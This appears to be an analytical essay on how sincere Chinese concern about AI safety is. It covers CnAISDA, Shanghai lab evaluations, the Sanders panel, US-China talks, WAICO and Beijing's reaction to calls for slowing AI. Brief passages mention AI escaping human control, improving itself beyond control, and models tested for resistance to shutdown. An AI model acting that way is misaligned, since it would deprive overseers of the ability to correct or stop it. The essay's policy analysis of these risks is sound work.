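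CnAISDA represents China abroad and advises the government at home, but it has few powers in either role. Britain gave its institute £50 million a year and more than 100 staff, and the institute tests frontier models. In mid-2025, Singer and colleagues found no sign that CnAISDA had its own staff, research teams or budget, and it did not test models itself. Its website was only in English. Its English name puts safety before development, and its Chinese name reverses the order.

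These details fit the diplomatic-use claim. Foreign safety institutes had formed a network without China, and according to DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025), Beijing positioned the association to gain a place in international talks. Singer and colleagues also think the government backed it mainly to take part in global discussions, but they believe its leading experts are genuinely concerned about catastrophic risks. The history supports them. For months before the launch, groups in Beijing and Shanghai competed to become China's safety institute, and several websites claimed to represent one, so the experts appear to have been lobbying a government that was still undecided.

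The launch document is less one-sided than the name. The English version proposes "early warning thresholds" for AI that could cause a catastrophe or threaten humanity's survival. The Chinese version names the same risks but is somewhat less specific about what to do, proposing early warning without thresholds.

### What the laboratories publish

The institutions differ in how much safety research they do, which takes more effort than signing a statement. According to *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?*, the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory has done much of China's best work on testing AI for dangerous capabilities. Its director, Zhou Bowen, argues that safety and capabilities should advance at the same rate, which he calls the "AI-45° Law" after the diagonal line this would make on a graph. BAAI has produced much less safety research, despite Huang's many warnings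 and his call to invest as much in addressing risks as in development.

Even in Shanghai, the work does not always match the description. Zhou presents the laboratory's SafeWork research as a move from making AI safe to making safe AI. According to the blog post, there is no obvious fundamental difference between how its main model, SafeWork-R1, was trained and the standard methods for frontier models. Still, a laboratory that pays researchers to look for dangerous capabilities gives up time and computing power it could spend building better models. This is a moderately costly signal, though the prestige of published research weakens it.

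Chinese evaluators can test for both political content and frontier risk, which is relevant to Colville's doubts about the company pledge. Singer and colleagues report that members of CnAISDA have checked models for answers that harm China's image and for advice on creating dangerous chemicals. The quality of these evaluations is sometimes unclear.

Sheehan found in 2024 that China's leading AI companies had published relatively little safety research and that most Chinese work on the subject came from universities. Some companies have taken the easier step of signing the international Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Zhipu signed in Seoul in 2024, and 01.AI and MiniMax signed in Paris in 2025.

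Censorship is a poor explanation for this gap. State-backed laboratories publish tests for dangerous capabilities without apparent trouble, although Jack Ma's experience may explain why a chief executive avoids speeches about the future of humanity. A company that publishes no tests is more likely to be saving money, protecting its reputation or neglecting the problem. It could also be testing in private, which might make its models safer, but outsiders could not check the results.

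### The Sanders panel

On April 29, 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders held a public discussion at the US Capitol on the existential threat from AI. The American physicist Max Tegmark and the University of Montreal researcher David Krueger took part, and Zeng and Xue joined online from China, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Sanders Convenes Chinese and American Computer Scientists to Warn of Threat* (2026).

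Zeng said that nobody had scientific evidence or a practical method for keeping superintelligence safe, and that he, Xue and Tegmark had backed a statement calling for a stop to it. He added that completely safe AI might be scientifically impossible. Xue said that China tries to regulate quickly and correct its mistakes later, and acknowledged that its system "still has weaknesses and problems here and there". He rejected the idea of a race between the two countries and proposed that they develop safety standards together. The transcript is in Pekingnology's *Bernie Sanders invited two Chinese AI researchers to talk safety cooperation*.

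Their remarks show how filtering might work without a script. Xue cited the 2023 generative AI rules as a response to new technology and did not mention their political requirements. When Sanders asked about children, he said that China's internet rules keep information safe for children and society. Neither man brought up censorship or surveillance, and none of the questions they answered was about either. But Xue works at the same university as Lao and would not have needed instructions to avoid those subjects.

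Tsinghua posted Xue's answers, including his admission of weaknesses, in *Strengthening AI Governance and International Cooperation to Address Global Challenges* (2026). In Pekingnology's transcript, he calls AI a change that people must learn to "cope with", where Tsinghua's has "embrace". The difference may only mean that the university used his prepared notes.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the investor Marc Andreessen criticized Sanders before the discussion began for including Chinese scientists, Semafor's *Sanders convenes US, Chinese scientists on AI* (2026) reported. Sanders replied that if Trump could sit down with Xi, leading scientists from the two countries could sit down together. Fox News pointed out that Xue chairs a committee backed by the science ministry and that the Party funds his university. Those ties are relevant, especially when Xue describes Chinese regulation,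 because he helped shape it.

Sam Lyman of the Bitcoin Policy Institute went further, calling the event "such an obvious psyop" in WIRED's *China Didn't Make Americans Hate Data Centers* (2026). The Washington Examiner's *The US-China AI war heats up* charged that Beijing "appears to be orchestrating" a campaign against American data centers through Sanders. But Sanders organized the panel, Zeng had been giving similar warnings for at least three years, and neither Chinese speaker mentioned data centers. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told WIRED that American and Chinese officials and experts had held high-level discussions before.

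OpenAI found a covert China-linked operation that tried to influence the American debate by exploiting worries about energy prices and the local effects of data centers. There was no evidence that it had meaningful reach beyond its own accounts. The operation is separate from the panel. Samm Sacks said in Capelouto's *China becomes a scapegoat for US data center backlash* (2026) that Chinese state media tend to take advantage of arguments already under way in the United States. State media could do the same with Zeng's warnings without having had any part in them.

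Zeng's call to stop superintelligence applies to Chinese laboratories as much as American ones, but he did not name a Chinese company or criticize his government's plans for AI. If he did either in public and kept his post, outsiders would have better evidence of how freely he can speak.

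## What Beijing gains from safety diplomacy and what it has given up

Diplomats decide what to do with the warnings of Zeng and other Chinese scientists, whatever the scientists themselves believe. The diplomatic-use claim, that Beijing uses safety talk for other ends, is about those diplomats and the leaders who instruct them. Outsiders can check it against three years of talks, agreements and refusals.

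### The trade that skeptics expect

Emily de la Bruyère and Nathan Picarsic, senior fellows at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, made an early version of this argument in Force Distance Times' *Cooperate or Compete?* (March 2024), after the Biden administration had hinted that it wanted to work with China on AI safety. They expected Beijing to offer cooperation in return for looser restrictions on American technology and data. They also expected it to help write agreements that made American companies less competitive, break those agreements, and then demand more concessions for keeping its word.

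Their evidence is China's record in other fields. In 2006 China signed an agreement that put a Westinghouse reactor at the center of its nuclear energy program. Over the next decade, they write, entities tied to the Chinese government stole designs and data from the company, and by 2020 China had a state-owned competitor. China voted for United Nations sanctions on North Korea, yet in 2022 the G7 countries and others were asking it to stop helping North Korea import banned petroleum products. It withheld information about Covid-19 early in the outbreak, and it kept building coal plants while making climate pledges.

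Westinghouse is the closest match, because China did gain technology from that cooperation. But the reactor deal was about technology from the start, while experts can compare safety tests without handing over a model. Even so, Sheehan warns in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (2026) that knowing how to test for a dangerous capability can sometimes help someone build it. The other three cases are about bad faith, but a government can believe in a danger and still break a promise about it. China's coal plants, for example, do not show that its leaders doubt climate change. De la Bruyère and Picarsic also list only failures. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) reports that the two countries had recently solved several drug cases together and caught dozens of suspects, though that is China's own account.

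In *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, written shortly before Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026, Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations argues that China's leaders worry mainly about falling further behind the United States. He put China eight months behind and thought its leaders saw safety talks as a way to get the technology they needed to catch up. He adds that Chinese military strategists describe arms control as a "struggle" in which great powers protect their advantages, and believe that Soviet concessions contributed to the Soviet Union's decline. China's leaders have also never been through a crisis like the Cuban Missile Crisis. American and Soviet negotiators had achieved nothing of substance before that crisis, but nine months after it they signed a hotline agreement and a partial nuclear test ban.

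McGuire accepts that both countries have an interest in keeping terrorists from building a biological weapon with AI, but he argues that Beijing will not limit its own AI while it thinks it can still catch up. He therefore recommends narrow talks and much tighter export controls. He thinks the controls could widen the American lead to 18 or 24 months. Like Aschenbrenner, he expects a workable bargain only after the United States is well ahead.

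### What happened in Geneva

McGuire's main evidence is a single meeting, the first talks on AI between the American and Chinese governments, held in Geneva on May 14, 2024, after Biden and Xi met the previous November. He says the Americans sent leading technical experts who outlined the greatest shared risks, while the Chinese sent diplomats who complained about export controls. McGuire led US-China AI policy at the National Security Council under Biden, so he probably knows more about the talks than most people who write about them, but he is also describing the work of an administration he served.

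The two governments' statements support part of McGuire's account. Keaten and Chan (2024), in *In first AI dialogue, U.S. cites 'misuse' of AI by China*, report that the Chinese side "expressed a stern stance" on American restrictions. But McGuire leaves out that the Americans also raised a complaint, which they described in their statement as "the misuse of AI, including by the PRC", without specifying the misuse. Both governments called the talks constructive, and the Chinese statement acknowledged that AI poses risks.

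There is little dispute about who attended the meeting. According to Geopolitechs, some Americans complained privately that the Chinese delegation leaned toward diplomats and policy generalists and did not seriously discuss frontier risk. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) names the heads of the American team as Seth Center of the State Department and Tarun Chhabra, then at the White House and later Anthropic's witness before Congress. It also says that China sent political and foreign policy officials, but it calls the meeting a mismatch and attributes the drift into politics and trade to the two delegations' different expertise.

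That is a charitable reading, since Beijing chose its own delegation. But China had no national AI safety body to draw on in May 2024. CnAISDA, its counterpart to the foreign safety institutes, launched nine months later.

A better-matched meeting would help settle the matter. McGuire would expect Chinese engineers to return to chips, because they would have the same instructions as the diplomats. MacCarthy and Schonander would expect the engineers to talk about testing. In July 2026, MacCarthy and Schonander passed on a rumor that Beijing might send Cai Qi, a member of the Party's top leadership body, to the next round, which would give the Chinese side more authority but no more expertise.

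Later events also complicate the idea that Beijing talks about safety to get chips. In November 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Chinese buyers had ordered few of Nvidia's H200s, the best AI chip they could buy under license, because China was trying to build its own (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Beijing may be waiting for better chips, but it does not seem desperate for the ones it can already buy.

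### Nuclear weapons as a "class of one"

In November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", so Beijing has accepted at least one limit on its use of AI. McGuire calls this a sensible and important step, but thinks nuclear weapons are likely "a class of one". He sees no other military capability for which either government would willingly give up the advantages of AI. The statement also did not limit how China develops the technology.

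MacCarthy and Schonander disagree with McGuire about what talks should aim for, but their description of the statement supports his case. They write that it was not a formal agreement and that neither government's restraint depended on the other's. Both already favored the policy, so negotiators only had to settle when and how to announce it. Xi would want to keep AI from making the decision to use nuclear weapons whether or not he worried about runaway AI, because he would want to keep that power himself. The statement is therefore little evidence of concern about frontier risk, even though the policy is valuable.

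Two years later, Bessent described an agreement that would prove McGuire wrong. After Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19, 2026, he told CNBC that both sides agreed "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), reports only that Xi asked for coordination on safety risks and for AI to remain under human control, and quotes no such agreement. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither government has explained how the military understanding would work.

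Beijing's silence suggests that Xi may have agreed to less than Bessent described, since a government that wanted credit for restraint would normally advertise it. Only one member of McGuire's class has been confirmed so far.

### The governance offensive

Much of China's AI diplomacy is aimed at countries other than the United States. China followed Xi's 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative with a capacity-building plan in 2024 and a Global AI Governance Action Plan in 2025. On July 16, 2026, the day before Xi's speech in Shanghai, 29 countries signed the founding agreement of the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO).

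*World AI Cooperation Organisation established in Shanghai* summarizes a Chinese research institute's description of WAICO's work. The organization is supposed to coordinate rules on classifying the risks of large models and on algorithm transparency. It will also have a fund for training and computing infrastructure in developing countries, and will help members respond to deepfakes and cross-border AI attacks. The institute does not list addressing loss of control as a task, though members could include it in their risk classification.

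Kendra Schaefer, in DigiChina, describes WAICO as a deliberate counterweight to Western-led bodies and a way to bring developing countries onto Chinese AI systems. She notes that China's earlier attempts to found technology governance organizations were not particularly successful, and she wants to see a broader membership before she believes this one is gaining traction. Johanna Costigan, also in DigiChina, points out that Washington is not the intended audience. China's offer to protect countries from exclusion probably matters more to leaders of countries without frontier laboratories.

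Audrye Wong and Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute argue in *China's AI Governance Offensive Threatens U.S. Tech Leadership* (2026) that Chinese rules spread through international standards bodies, regional agreements and, above all, infrastructure. Chinese authorities filed 505 proposals with the two main international standards organizations in 2025. Since 2017, Chinese companies have made investments or won contracts worth more than $22 billion in digital infrastructure across 106 countries. A ministry that buys Huawei equipment and takes advice from Chinese consultants may find it convenient to copy Chinese regulations too.

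One Chinese standard requires developers to sample 4,000 items from each source of training data and reject the source if more than 5% contain "illegal and negative" information, a category that includes political content. Chinese developers already follow the rule, but if another country adopted it, an American company would have to build a separate model, leave the market or accept the censorship. Google faced a similar choice in China, where it launched a censored search engine in 2006 and withdrew in 2010. It abandoned a plan to return after employees protested in 2018.

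Wong and Fedasiuk have better evidence of China's ambitions than of its success. The $22 billion covers projects such as telecom networks and city surveillance, and buying these does not commit a country to Chinese rules for chatbots. Their clearest examples of shared AI standards are announcements with Laos and Cambodia. They also acknowledge a debate over whether the many proposals reflect real expertise or an effort to raise the count.

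Their argument holds even if Chinese officials are sincere, because Beijing could gain markets and prestige either way. The argument explains Chinese promises of "inclusive" AI and help for developing countries better than it explains warnings about loss of control. A government trying to sell AI systems abroad has little commercial reason to warn customers that the technology might escape human control. It might still do so to look responsible, roughly the motive Xiaomeng Lu suggested after Xi's speech.

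### Beijing's answer to Amodei

China's professed concern faced its hardest test in September 2026, when Dario Amodei asked AI companies to slow the pace of progress for the sake of safety. Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman expressed similar views. *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, records Beijing's reaction. On September 14, the foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only hamper good AI governance. Two days later, the Global Times quoted Chinese experts who called the American proposal an attempt to contain China. One of them, the telecom analyst Ma Jihua, predicted that no company would slow down.

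Some Americans suspect that China promotes fear of AI to slow the United States. *US, China Psy-Op Accusations Signal Deep Distrust on AI Regulation* (Siegel, 2026) quotes Trump's claim that there was a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centers and that only China was happy about it. But Chinese officials attacked Amodei's proposal. If Beijing were running such a ploy, it should have welcomed the proposal, because the heads of leading American companies were asking for what it supposedly wanted.

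A defender of the ploy theory could answer that Beijing was smarter to criticize the slowdown, because Chinese approval would have discredited it in Washington. That is possible, but if the theory can explain both praise and criticism, neither is evidence for it.

The reaction better fits the view that Chinese officials speak warmly of safety until someone proposes a restraint that would require China to give something up, and then find a reason to decline. But officials who were worried about AI and distrusted Washington could have reacted the same way. Amodei also called for tighter controls on chip exports to China and a crackdown on Chinese laboratories that copy American models, so his proposal would have helped preserve the American lead. He also could not commit the US government to it. The day after Guo spoke, House Speaker Mike Johnson said that a moratorium would make the United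 States lose its competitive edge over China.

Beijing could have rejected Amodei's terms and suggested its own, such as a slowdown without new chip controls. Guo called instead for open and inclusive development, and no one in Qi's article offers a Chinese plan for restraint. This is only weak evidence against the idea that Beijing is deeply worried, because Washington would almost certainly have refused such an offer, so Beijing could have made it without intending to slow down.

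The episode does not fit the scripting claim well. On the day Guo complained of fearmongering, the standards committee TC260 published its warning that AI might improve itself beyond human control. Officials could believe both, since Guo was objecting to American motives and the committee was describing a technical danger, but a single office scripting both statements would probably have avoided the apparent conflict.

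The evidence for the filtering claim is stronger. Besides Ma, Qi quoted two trade researchers but none of the Chinese AI scientists who had warned for years about loss of control. Some of those scientists might have agreed with part of Amodei's proposal, but Global Times readers would not have learned that from the article.

### The Chinese case against American sincerity

Chinese suspicion of American motives also appears in state media. Siegel describes an August 30 commentary, from an account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV, that repeated the familiar demand that Washington regulate its own companies first. After Amodei's essay, another Global Times article accused him of a "hidden agenda" to curb China's AI development. Siegel observes, drawing on an interview with Matt Sheehan, that leaders may see a mix of conflicting views in their own country's debate but a grand conspiracy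 in their rival's.

The suspicion has some basis. McGuire openly recommends combining safety talks with a "maximum pressure" campaign to widen the American lead. Anthropic gave outside organizations access to its Mythos model to help them defend against cyberattacks. The program grew to 150 organizations in 15 countries, but MacCarthy and Schonander report that it included no Chinese institutions and that Amodei refused a Chinese think tank's request for access. Anthropic had obvious security reasons to refuse. A Chinese skeptic could still cite the refusal much as de la Bruyère and Picarsic cite Westinghouse, though neither example shows that the rival's fear is fake.

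Distrust also makes China's refusals harder to interpret. According to Geopolitechs, some Chinese experts fear that joint testing could become a way to spy on Chinese companies, and inspectors who asked to see inside a model would probably cross a red line. Others doubt that Congress or a future president would honor a deal. Even a government that deeply feared losing control of AI might turn inspectors away for these reasons.

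### What the summits put in writing

Trump and Xi met three times between May and November 2026. After the first meeting, in Beijing, the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) listed 200 Boeing aircraft and at least $17 billion a year in farm purchases but did not mention AI. Bessent said separately that the countries would "set up a protocol" to help keep AI models away from nonstate actors. On May 19, Guo confirmed that the two countries would begin a dialogue.

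Both governments put the dialogue in writing after Xi's visit to Washington in September. Xinhua listed AI seventh among the visit's eight outcomes. The governments agreed to discuss AI's risks and benefits, with the next exchange due in November, and to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, found it unclear what kind of incident would justify using the channel or what each side would have to tell the other. The White House said the two governments had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", but Xinhua's list still calls it AI.

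In Shenzhen in November, Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation and Xi again called for human control of AI, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). Three days before they met, the US Commerce Department had further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent in overseas data centers. If Beijing hoped safety talks would loosen those controls, the talks had made little progress toward that goal.

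Beijing has given up little. Nothing in the September agreement requires a Chinese laboratory to delay or withhold a model. Analysts cited by Geopolitechs worry that bilateral talks would weaken China's claim to represent developing countries through the United Nations. Any such loss would be small, and Beijing also gains status from negotiating with Washington as an equal.

The talks could still produce better evidence than the statements around them. Sheehan argues that they do not require trust. An American delegate cannot just take a Chinese official's word that he takes a risk "very seriously", but a detailed discussion often shows whether the other side has thought hard about the problem. Like McGuire, Sheehan opposes trading chips for safety promises, and he would walk away if that trade were all the Chinese wanted. American experts could begin by asking which Chinese models have been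 tested for resistance to shutdown, how they were tested and what the testers found.
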